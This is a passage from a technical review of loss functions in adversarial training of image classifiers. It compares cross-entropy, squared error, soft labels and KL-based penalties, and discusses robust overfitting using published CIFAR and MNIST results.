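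The 2023 ranking does not show which losses the leading entries use in 2026. Researchers have continued to find gains in other parts of the adversarial training recipe. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model's internal representations as well as the images it generates, and reports consistent improvements from training classifiers to align with those representations. These improvements come from an additional training signal, so they are not evidence for either cross-entropy or squared error over the other.

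## Loss choice and robust overfitting

The measured advantage of squared error depends heavily on the checkpoint tested. In Liu's runs with the standard stepped schedule, squared error on probabilities gives robust accuracy 0.55 points higher than cross-entropy at the best checkpoint and 3.66 points higher at the last epoch. The gap grows because robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on test images, is larger with cross-entropy.

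Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measured it on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then declined. The table gives the highest robust accuracy during training and the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best | Final | Fall |
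|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 in $\ell_2$ | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| SVHN | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Robust overfitting seldom has a counterpart in ordinary training, where the test loss usually keeps improving along with the training loss. It also differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

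Rice and colleagues showed that the choice of checkpoint can badly distort a comparison between training objectives. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers saw as a large improvement over standard adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES for the full training schedule, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. Early stopping had therefore helped at least as much as the new objective.

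Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images can inflate the reported accuracy, but the effect seems small here. Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images and got 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Early stopping does lower clean accuracy. Liu's cross-entropy network was 81.48% accurate on clean images at its best checkpoint and 84.00% at the end of training.

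### Less overfitting or a higher peak

Liu's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 allow a rough split of squared error's gain. All the figures are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255.

| Schedule and augmentation | Loss | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped | Cross-entropy | 47.88 | 41.07 | 6.81 |
| Stepped | Squared error on probabilities | 48.43 | 44.73 | 3.70 |
| Stepped | Rescaled squared error on logits | 45.49 | 41.97 | 3.52 |
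| Stepped, random erasing | Cross-entropy | 47.55 | 45.52 | 2.03 |
| Stepped, random erasing | Squared error on probabilities | 49.75 | 47.39 | 2.36 |
| Stepped, random erasing | Rescaled squared error on logits | 46.04 | 44.82 | 1.22 |
| One-cycle | Cross-entropy | Not reported | 45.19 | – |
| One-cycle | Squared error on probabilities | Not reported | 48.04 | – |
| One-cycle | Rescaled squared error on logits | Not reported | 48.59 | – |
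| One-cycle, IDBH | Cross-entropy | 50.66 | 50.00 | 0.66 |
| One-cycle, IDBH | Rescaled squared error on logits | 51.54 | 51.54 | 0.00 |

A loss can lead cross-entropy at the final checkpoint because it had a higher peak, because it fell less afterwards, or both. Subtracting the rows gives the size of each part:

| Set-up | Loss | Final lead over cross-entropy | From a higher peak | From a smaller fall |
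|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped | On probabilities | 3.66 | 0.55 | 3.11 |
| Stepped | On logits | 0.90 | −2.39 | 3.29 |
| Stepped, random erasing | On probabilities | 1.87 | 2.20 | −0.33 |
| Stepped, random erasing | On logits | −0.70 | −1.51 | 0.81 |
| One-cycle, IDBH | On logits | 1.54 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Less overfitting accounts for 85% of the final gain from squared error on probabilities with ordinary augmentation, but none of it with random erasing, where the whole gain comes from a higher peak. Erasing had already removed most of cross-entropy's overfitting, which left little for a change of loss to reduce. At the final checkpoint, squared error alone adds 3.66 points to cross-entropy's 41.07% and erasing alone adds 4.45, but together they add 6.32, less than the sum of 8.11.

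These are single runs, although other groups have reproduced some of the results. Two other groups measured falls of 5.90 and 5.93 points for cross-entropy with a similar ResNet-18, so the smaller fall of 3.70 is probably a real reduction. Rice and colleagues tested cutout, which is nearly the same as random erasing, and found a fall of 2.1 points under PGD and no higher peak than before. These findings closely match Liu's cross-entropy rows.

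Without IDBH, squared error beats cross-entropy under the one-cycle schedule by 2.85 points when applied to probabilities and 3.40 when applied to logits. Liu reports only the final scores for these runs, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from reduced overfitting. At least part of it does, because Liu's curves show test loss rising again late in training with cross-entropy but continuing to fall with both forms of squared error. The final score for squared error on probabilities, 48.04%, is about the same as cross-entropy's best score under the stepped schedule, 47.88%. Squared error may therefore let a trainer skip early stopping.

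A small drop in robust accuracy after its peak does not by itself make a loss better. Under the stepped schedule, rescaled squared error on logits drops by only 3.52 points, but its peak is low and it ends barely above cross-entropy. Its initial learning rate was also 100 times lower, which could reduce overfitting with any loss.

The split doesn't fully separate causes either. The peak comes when the damage from overfitting starts to outweigh the gains from further learning, so a method that delays the damage can also raise the peak. Some of the gain attributed to a higher peak in the table may therefore have the same cause as the smaller fall.

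### Memorised labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels. Some training images lie close to the boundary between classes, and no network should be highly confident about their worst-case perturbed versions, but training with one-hot labels pushes it towards full confidence anyway. In this account, the network learns the easier images first, then memorises the hard ones after the learning rate drops, which makes it less robust on new images.

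Networks have the capacity to memorize training labels even under attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, even when they were attacked. Standard adversarial training failed to converge on the random labels, apparently because its gradient changes abruptly as the weights move. It did converge when training began with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on perturbed ones.

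They give two pieces of evidence that memorisation causes robust overfitting. First, the overfitting doesn't occur when the perturbation limit is small, where a one-hot label is more reasonable. Second, they trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation), so the difficulty of the hard images comes from the data, not from chance in one training run. But images with good labels can also be hard for every network, so the agreement doesn't show that the labels are at fault.

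*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) suggests that a network can memorise wrong training labels with little harm to its clean accuracy and still become much easier to attack. In its experiments, as the share of wrong labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Dong, Xu and colleagues make a different claim about CIFAR-10, whose labels they accept as correct for the clean images.

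### Labels that the attack makes wrong

Dong, Liu and Shang go further and attribute robust overfitting to label noise that the perturbation itself creates. In their main experiment, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an adversarially trained network, so that the attack wouldn't change during training. They then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, test error still rose late in training. It didn't rise when they used the original images or added random Gaussian noise at a scale as large as 80/255.

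Behaviour like robust overfitting can therefore occur without an attack that adapts to the network at each step, and large changes to the pixels aren't enough to cause it. The experiment is less decisive about the role of labels. Adversarial perturbations differ from Gaussian noise in their effect on the true class, but they also target features that a network uses to classify images. A new network might overfit to those features even if a person would still give the image its original label. The perturbation limit of 16/255 is also twice the usual 8/255.

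Dong, Liu and Shang also found that overfitting gets worse with a larger perturbation limit and lessens when they keep only the training images that an ensemble of networks classifies most confidently. Both results fit their account and the memorisation account equally well, since a network doesn't need to memorise images that are classified confidently.

Dong, Liu and Shang's most distinctive result comes from very long training. In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. When they trained a WRN-28-5 adversarially at a fixed learning rate, its robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only got worse after reaching its best performance, and a small one improved throughout. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate, but had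 trained for far fewer epochs.

Theory also suggests that fitting the training set perfectly needn't be harmful. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks exist with almost no adversarial training error and good robustness on new data. The result holds under conditions on data quality, class separation and perturbation size, and the necessary network size depends on how smooth the target function is. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find one, and it gives no reason to prefer either loss.

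### When the robust error falls too far

Pang and colleagues explain overfitting using SCORE, the error measured against the true class probabilities at the perturbed image. Once the ordinary robust error $R$ drops below the constant $C$, reducing $R$ further eventually increases SCORE.

In their toy problem, the turn came at about 0.12 with the $\ell_2$ distance as the loss. They repeated the run with KL divergence and found a similar turn when the robust KL error reached $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the robust KL error of a network that outputs the true probabilities. The theorem alone gives a threshold that is reached later, $C_{\ell_1}^2/2$. In the earlier two-point example, $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.269 and $C_{\ell_1}^2/2$ is 0.18.

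The demonstration, however, doesn't reproduce what Rice and colleagues observed. They saw the robust loss rise on test images while it fell on training images. The toy problem has so much training data that training and test losses should hardly differ, and the ordinary robust error keeps falling. Only SCORE rises, and a rise in SCORE need not reduce robust accuracy. The toy problem shows a flaw in the objective that more data wouldn't fix, whereas robust overfitting in practice involves a gap between training and test loss. Pang and colleagues say their explanation isn't conclusive.

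Loss clipping could better test whether robust overfitting begins when the loss gets too low. If it does, keeping the loss above a minimum should have the largest effect in the final epochs. Pang and colleagues report clipped and unclipped results only at the best checkpoint, where the expected effect is smallest.

### Bias and variance

Liu looked for the cause in how much a network's predictions depend on the particular images used to train it. He split the training set in two, trained a network on each half and compared their outputs. If $f$ is one network's output and $\bar f$ is the average over networks, the expected squared error separates into

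$$\mathbb{E}\|y - f\|^2 = \|y - \bar f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|f - \bar f\|^2$$

The first part is the bias, the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance, the disagreement between networks. (Liu omits the squares from the formula, but it needs them to hold in general.) An overfitted network typically has high variance because it has learned details specific to its own training images.

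Networks trained with rescaled squared error on logits, at perturbation limits from 1/255 to 20/255, had extremely low variance on both clean and attacked images, and their bias hardly changed with the limit. Cross-entropy networks had much higher variance and bias under attack when the training limit was small. Random erasing and the one-cycle schedule also lowered variance, which fits their effect on overfitting.

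The comparison between losses is hard to interpret because the outputs are on different scales. Suppose Liu measured softmax probabilities and used $M = 1$. A perfectly fitted output then has a softmax probability of 0.232 for the target class and 0.085 for each of the others. If two such networks choose different classes, the squared distance between their predictions is 0.043, compared with 2 for two fully confident networks, so the variance would be about 47 times smaller for the same disagreement. Raw logits would have a similar problem, because cross-entropy doesn't fix their scale. Counting how often the two networks choose different classes would avoid the dependence on scale.

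Liu describes variance as the main contributor to robust overfitting but finds that bias makes up most of the error under attack. He also varied the perturbation limit instead of following the networks from epoch to epoch, so the measurements don't show whether variance rises as robust accuracy falls. Liu doesn't report a bias-variance comparison for squared error on probabilities.

### Which explanations favour squared error

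If one-hot labels do the damage, squared error on probabilities should overfit less, because it pushes less hard towards them. When a single wrong class holds all the non-target probability, squared error's gradient on the target logit is cross-entropy's multiplied by

$$4p_t(1-p_t)$$

Squared error therefore acts like cross-entropy with a weight on each image. The weight is 1 at $p_t = 0.5$, 0.36 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.04 at 0.01 and 0.99. Images that the network gets badly wrong have little influence, as do images it already classifies correctly with near-full confidence. If the true probability after the attack is 0.9 and the network already outputs 0.9, squared error still pushes the prediction towards 1, but about a third as hard as cross-entropy does.

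This argument does not depend on the non-target term. Half the squared $\ell_1$ distance has the same weights and should resist memorisation equally well. The evidence that squared error overfits less is therefore not evidence that it makes good use of information about the wrong classes.

The same explanations predict that cross-entropy would overfit less with better labels, and better labels help more than changing the loss does. Dong, Liu and Shang's soft labels cut the fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.93 points to 0.25. Dong, Xu and colleagues cut it from 5.90 to 0.97 by penalising departures from a running average of the network's own predictions. Accuracy at their best checkpoint also rose from 47.74% to 50.59%, which supports the idea that less memorisation can raise peak accuracy. Moving a little probability evenly to the other classes still left a fall of 4.63 points.

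Squared error's smaller fall in robust test accuracy could also be due to slower training. With one rival class, its gradient is never larger than cross-entropy's, so at the same learning rate the network may fit the training images more slowly and have less time to overfit. Comparing the losses at equal robust accuracy on the training images, instead of at the same epoch, would test this.

SCORE's account of robust overfitting gives no reason to expect squared error to be less prone to it than other losses. For every loss the account covers, further training can do harm once the loss falls below some level, and Pang and colleagues demonstrated overfitting with the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of squared error. The account supports setting a floor on the loss or using a target that changes with the input.

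Rescaled squared error on logits probably resists overfitting because it limits the network's confidence. It can't do so by ignoring hard images, because its gradient is strongest on bad mistakes. Liu tested a similar limit by adding to cross-entropy a penalty on the squared length of the logit vector. That network reached 50.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.59% for rescaled squared error, but its clean accuracy was three points lower.

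## Other ways to use non-target probabilities

A trainer doesn't need squared error to make the loss depend on the wrong classes. Cross-entropy ignores how a prediction spreads probability over them only because a one-hot label multiplies their terms by zero. With a soft label $y'$, every class that has a share of the label contributes:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y', p) = -y'_t \log p_t - \sum_{j\neq t} y'_j \log p_j$$

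Label smoothing is the simplest way to make such a label. It takes a share $s$ of the one-hot label and divides it evenly among all $K$ classes. With four classes and $s = 0.1$, the label becomes (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). The predictions (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.58, 0.01, 0.01) both have a cross-entropy of 0.916 against the one-hot label, but against the smoothed label the first has 0.968 and the second 1.091. Like squared error, smoothing favours an even spread across the wrong classes, regardless of which one is plausible.

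A soft label that gives the wrong classes different probabilities lets both cross-entropy and squared error distinguish between those classes. Suppose the label for an ambiguous picture is 0.9 cat, 0.09 dog and 0.01 truck. A prediction of 0.6 cat, 0.39 dog and 0.01 truck has a cross-entropy of 0.591, and swapping the dog and truck probabilities raises it to 0.884. Squared error against the soft label is also lower for the first prediction, at 0.180 compared with 0.241. Against a one-hot "cat" label, squared error is 0.312 for both predictions, because that label treats dog and truck alike.

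The gradient changes less than the loss value suggests. With a fixed soft label, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit $j$ is

$$p_j - y'_j = (p_j - y_j) + (y_j - y'_j)$$

The last bracket is a constant, so the gradient on the target logit still depends only on $p_t$, regardless of how the network distributes the remaining probability among the other classes. A soft label therefore moves the point at which training would stop, while squared error changes how strongly each image contributes to the gradient before that point.

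### Smoothing and logit penalties

Writing cross-entropy in terms of the logits shows what label smoothing adds. If $\bar z$ is the average of the $K$ logits, then

$$\mathrm{CE}(y', p) = \mathrm{CE}(y, p) + s\,(z_t - \bar z)$$

Label smoothing is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on how far the target logit rises above the average logit. With ten classes and smoothing parameter $s = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the target logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$, whereas with a one-hot label the loss keeps falling as this gap grows.

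Liu used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to compare smoothing with two more direct limits on the logits. One is the logit penalty described in the discussion of robust overfitting. The other, logit normalisation, divides the logit vector by a multiple of its length before the softmax, so the network can't raise its confidence by scaling up its outputs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
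|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 82.69 | 55.26 | 49.75 |
| Logit penalty | 80.41 | 54.11 | 50.24 |
| Logit normalisation | 80.23 | 58.80 | 46.38 |
| Rescaled squared error on logits | 83.44 | 56.15 | 50.59 |

Squared error leads the logit penalty by 0.35 points under AutoAttack, about the difference expected between two runs of the same method. Its 0.84-point lead over label smoothing is less likely to be chance. But label smoothing and the logit penalty each have a strength parameter, and Liu says such parameters are hard to adjust, so better settings might close either gap. On this evidence, cross-entropy with one extra term achieves most or all of the robust accuracy of squared error on logits. In clean accuracy, squared error has a clearer advantage over the logit penalty but leads label smoothing by only 0.75 points.

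The comparison is more informative about the size of the logits than about wrong classes, because rescaled squared error doesn't involve softmax probabilities and the logit penalty penalizes large target and non-target logits alike.

Logit normalisation scored far higher than the other methods in Liu's PGD test, but it lost 12.4 points under AutoAttack, compared with 5.6 for squared error. One likely reason is that short logit vectors give a nearly flat softmax, so PGD on cross-entropy pushes towards all nine wrong classes about equally instead of concentrating on the nearest wrong class. AutoAttack's margin loss avoids this problem because the scale of the logits doesn't affect it.

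### Choosing the label by calculation

Smoothing gives every image the same kind of label. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, instead calculated the best label for each training image in problems with two classes. They drew a graph with one point per image and joined two images of different classes whenever the attacker could move both to the same place. The classifier must give a single prediction there, so if $q_u$ and $q_v$ are the lowest probabilities that an attacker can force on the correct classes of two joined images, then

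$$q_u + q_v \le 1$$

Minimising the average of $-\log q_v$ over all images under these constraints gives the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack, and the values of $q_v$ that achieve this minimum can serve as soft labels.

Suppose one cat image conflicts with three dog images and there are no other conflicts. The sum to minimise is $-\log q - 3\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the cat image's probability of "cat". The minimum is at $q = 1/4$, so the optimal label assigns the cat image a probability of 3/4 of being a dog. Training on labels like this would teach the network some wrong answers, so Bhagoji and colleagues set a minimum probability for the correct class.

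They trained a ResNet-18 with these clipped labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and measured cross-entropy under AutoAttack. The limits are in $\ell_2$ distance.

| Labels | Test loss, limit 4.6 | Test loss, limit 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.348 | 0.451 |
| Clipped soft labels | 0.331 | 0.420 |

On the training images, the soft labels closed a little over half of the gap between the one-hot loss and the theoretical minimum loss. The paper's caption mislabels these losses as robust accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues also report fewer errors under attack on the MNIST datasets for a range of limits.

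The method adds little at the usual limits. For the tested pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the theoretical minimum stays at zero until the limit reaches about 4, eight times the standard $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255. Below that, no two training images of different classes conflict, so the optimal labels are one-hot. The trained networks still failed on nearly half of the test images at a limit of 1. Conflicts between training images therefore can't explain why soft labels help on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit. These problems also have only one wrong class, so the experiment tests how confident a label should be, but not how to divide the remaining probability among wrong classes.

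### Taking the label from a teacher

A teacher network can supply labels that vary by image and indicate which wrong classes are plausible, as in Dong, Liu and Shang's two-stage method. Another example, listed by Liu, is KD-SWA, which combines distillation with weight averaging. It reached 50.42% with cross-entropy and the stepped schedule, against 47.88% for ordinary adversarial training. Rescaled squared error reached 50.61% with random erasing and the one-cycle schedule. These recipes differ in too many ways to show which loss is better, but cross-entropy can reach the same level as rescaled squared error.

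A robust teacher is expensive, because someone has to train it adversarially first. In 2024, Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, used a teacher that had seen only clean images, which they say costs about a tenth as much to train. Their student never uses the one-hot labels directly. Its loss has the form

$$w\,\big[D(p(x), g(x)) + D(p(x'), g(x))\big] + D(p(x), p(x'))$$

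where $g(x)$ is the teacher's output on the clean image, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $w$ is the weight on the teacher. The attack maximises the last term, as in TRADES.

They tried both KL divergence on probabilities and squared error on logits for $D$, using the same choice in the attack and the update. This directly compares the two losses when the labels are already soft. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

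| Dataset | Teacher weight $w$ | KL on probabilities | Squared error on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 79.96 / 49.91 | 81.12 / 50.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 84.71 / 49.46 | 86.33 / 50.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 84.68 / 47.26 | 87.71 / 48.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 55.73 / 24.33 | 52.88 / 22.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 57.68 / 25.09 | 59.08 / 23.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 58.74 / 23.56 | 62.25 / 24.20 |
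| CIFAR-100 | 0.4 | 60.14 / 22.17 | 65.12 / 23.32 |

On CIFAR-10, squared error at $w = 0.2$ has higher clean and robust accuracy than KL at every weight tested, so the choice of weight for KL doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, KL has the highest robust accuracy, 25.09%. Squared error is 0.9 points lower on robust accuracy but 4.6 points higher on clean accuracy.

Squared error might help here because a teacher trained on clean images is usually very confident about them. If its logits are (12, 4, 0), its probabilities are about 0.9997, 0.0003 and 0.000006. The logits for the two wrong classes differ by 4, but this difference has very little effect on KL divergence. It has a much larger effect on squared error between logits. If this is why squared error helps, the benefit comes from matching the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities, and squared error to a one-hot label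 wouldn't provide it.

With squared error at $w = 0.2$, the method also beat the group's own TRADES run on CIFAR-10, by 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy at the last epoch was 50.63%, so there was no sign of robust overfitting. Robust accuracy also varied less across the ten classes, with a standard deviation of 16.0 points, compared with 17.0 for TRADES. Al-Najjar and colleagues expected this because training on one-hot labels pushes the model toward full confidence even when classes resemble each other.

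### The squared error inside KL divergence

In the TRADES penalty, let $p$ be the clean prediction, which serves as the soft label, and let $q$ be the prediction on the perturbed image. Their logits are $u$ and $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i + \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The first sum is cross-entropy with $p$ as the label, and it is the only part that involves $q$. The gradient with respect to the perturbed logit $v_j$ is $q_j - p_j$, as for a fixed soft label.

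But $p$ isn't fixed. It comes from the same network, and the weight update moves it as well. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, split KL divergence into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with a soft label. The squared error comes from the gradient with respect to the clean logits. Because $\log(p_i/q_i)$ equals $u_i - v_i$ plus a term that is the same for every class, that gradient is

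$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial u_j} = p_j\Big[(u_j - v_j) - \sum_k p_k (u_k - v_k)\Big] = \sum_k p_j p_k \big[(u_j - u_k) - (v_j - v_k)\big]$$

Now take the squared error

$$W = \tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,\big[(u_j - u_k) - (v_j - v_k)\big]^2$$

and hold $v$ and the weights $w_{jk} = p_j p_k$ constant while differentiating. Each pair of classes appears twice in the sum, which turns the factor of 1/4 into 1, and the result is the same gradient. In an update, then, KL divergence acts like a soft-label cross-entropy on the perturbed logits plus a weighted squared error on the clean ones. The two sides have equal gradients, though not equal values.

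For example, let the clean prediction be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the perturbed prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient on the perturbed logits is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the update raises the perturbed image's target logit. The gradient on the clean logits is (0.176, −0.098, −0.078), so the update lowers the clean image's target logit by almost as much. The penalty therefore makes the two predictions agree partly by making the clean one less confident. Treating the clean prediction as a constant removes the squared-error part and keeps only the cross-entropy.

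With a one-hot label, $p_j p_k$ is zero for every pair of different classes, so $W$ disappears. This is why standard adversarial training with cross-entropy has no such term and TRADES does. It may also help explain why squared error improved robust accuracy less with TRADES than with standard adversarial training in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

The squared error inside KL divergence, which differs from the one Pang and colleagues used, compares gaps between logits and weights each pair of classes by their clean probabilities. A class with a clean probability of 0.001 gets very little weight, whereas plain squared error on logits gives it the same weight as any other class.

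### Matching one prediction to another

Several methods described as using "squared error" or "MSE" use it to compare two predictions, not a prediction and a label. Logit pairing, for example, penalises the squared distance between the logits on a clean image and on its perturbed version. This penalty is zero whenever the two sets of logits match, even if the predicted class is wrong or the network gives every image the same output. Training therefore needs a separate source of information about the correct class. Because the target is a full prediction, the penalty also depends on every class, whichever distance it uses. Results for these methods therefore don't show whether squared error should replace cross-entropy against a one-hot label.

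The evidence doesn't consistently favour squared error even for matching predictions. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast method that penalises the squared distance between the predictions at the start and end of the attack. Liu and Ojha argued that squared distance treats the two predictions too equally, and replaced it with KL divergence in both directions, weighted 50 and 20 on CIFAR-10. A further version adds a KL term that pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint.

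| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Under ten-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 81.58 | 56.08 | 49.51 |
| Two-way KL | 81.43 | 56.88 | 49.73 |
| Two-way KL plus clean term | 80.08 | 57.46 | 49.86 |

The gain from KL alone is 0.22 points under AutoAttack, small enough to be chance. Adding the clean term raises the gain to 0.35 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. When Wide ResNets were attacked at 16/255, twice the usual limit, the squared-distance version scored 34.81%, slightly better than the two KL versions at 33.70% and 34.59%.

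Small differences are to be expected because, when two predictions are close, KL divergence is nearly the same in both directions, and both values are close to the weighted squared error $W$. In the TRADES example, the values are 0.085 one way and 0.092 the other. Weights of 50 and 20 on the two directions then act much like a single weight of 70. The direction matters only when the attack has moved the prediction far.

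The same comparison includes guided adversarial training (GAT), an earlier method that penalises the distance between the clean and perturbed predictions. GAT beat standard adversarial training by 0.8 points under ten-step PGD but trailed it by 1.4 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it trailed by almost six points under AutoAttack. GAT is also a fast method whose attack takes less compute, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the shortfall.

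*AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses squared error to match the outputs of two networks. It builds on LBGAT, in which a small guide network learns from clean images and one-hot labels with cross-entropy. A larger network learns only by matching its logits on the perturbed image to the guide's logits on the clean one. The squared error between these logits updates both networks, so the guide also moves towards the larger network. AdaGAT adds a second copy of this squared error, with a weight of 2.5, that updates only the guide. This makes the guide's gradient from the squared error 3.5 times as large.

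This lowers the guide's clean accuracy but makes its outputs easier to match under attack. With a WRN-34-10 as the larger network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.40 | 25.94 |
| LBGAT | 52.23 | 27.16 |
| AdaGAT, squared error | 53.59 | 27.69 |
| AdaGAT, square root of squared error | 53.87 | 27.79 |

On CIFAR-10, AdaGAT leads LBGAT by 1.4 to 1.6 points but TRADES by less than half a point. The weight on the loss matters more than its exact form. Raising the weight on the second copy from 1 to 2 added 1.2 points, while taking the square root added 0.3. The results tables list only robust accuracy for the larger network, so the gain may have reduced accuracy on clean images. Liu and colleagues kept squared error partly for consistency with LBGAT's loss, and their comparisons don't include a version that matches the two networks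 with KL divergence.

### Losses built around the wrong classes

A loss can also reward an even spread over the wrong classes explicitly. Guided complement entropy, which dates from 2019, first rescales the non-target probabilities so that they sum to one, $r_j = p_j/(1-p_t)$. It then minimises

$$p_t^{\,a} \sum_{j \neq t} r_j \log r_j$$

where the exponent $a$ is a small positive constant. The sum is minus the entropy of the wrong classes, so it is lowest when they share their probability equally. The factor $p_t^{\,a}$ makes that reward larger as the target class gains probability, which gives the network a reason to raise $p_t$.

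Complement entropy provides no training signal when a single wrong class holds all the non-target probability, because the loss and its gradient are then both zero whatever the value of $p_t$. For example, the predictions (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0) both get a loss of zero. A softmax never produces exact zeros, but it can come close, and an attack that drives an image towards one rival class tends to produce this kind of prediction. For such predictions, squared error on probabilities also has a small gradient when $p_t$ is 0.01, but at $p_t = 0.4$ its gradient is large while that of complement entropy is still close to zero. The original tests of complement entropy couldn't include AutoAttack, which appeared only in 2020.

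Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, take their losses from the S-divergences, a statistical family with two parameters, $b$ and $\lambda$. With a one-hot label, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{A}\Big[\sum_i p_i^{1+b} - \frac{1+b}{B}\,p_t^B\Big], \qquad A = 1 + \lambda(1-b), \quad B = b - \lambda(1-b)$$

Several losses discussed above are special cases of this loss. At $b = 1$, it is squared error on probabilities for any value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, it is the Tsallis family that runs from squared error to cross-entropy. At $b = 0$, the sum of the $p_i$ is always 1, so the loss depends only on $p_t$ and becomes a form of generalised cross-entropy. The parameter $b$ controls how much the spread over wrong classes affects the loss, while $\lambda$ mainly changes the weight on badly misclassified images.

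Jana and Ghosh recommend $b$ of at most 0.1 and $\lambda$ between −1 and −0.5. These settings are close to the end of the family where the spread of probability across the wrong classes stops affecting the loss. For the predictions (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), the wrong classes contribute 0.51 and 0.57 to the sum at $b = 0.1$, compared with 0.12 and 0.36 at $b = 1$. If rSDNet works well at its recommended settings, information about the wrong classes probably isn't the main reason.

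The paper proves that the divergence is lowest when the prediction equals the true class probabilities. That holds when the label is the whole true distribution. But training uses one-hot labels, and averaging the loss over them gives a different objective unless $A = 1$. For example, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, $b = 0.1$ and $\lambda = -0.5$, the average loss is lowest when the prediction is about (0.76, 0.12, 0.12). So the recommended settings encourage overconfidence, unlike squared error or cross-entropy.

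The adversarial experiments in *rSDNet* differ from standard adversarial training because the perturbed images were fixed before training. Jana and Ghosh made perturbed MNIST digits once, by attacking a small separate network trained with cross-entropy. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on clean digits and on digits perturbed in the same way. They didn't attack the tested networks directly or use AutoAttack. With PGD images and a perturbation limit of 0.3, the best S-divergence setting reached 99.58% accuracy on perturbed digits and cross-entropy reached 99.49%, but both reached only about 65% on clean digits. The much higher accuracy on perturbed digits suggests that the networks had learned to recognise the perturbations, which carry information about the class, and relied less on the digits themselves.
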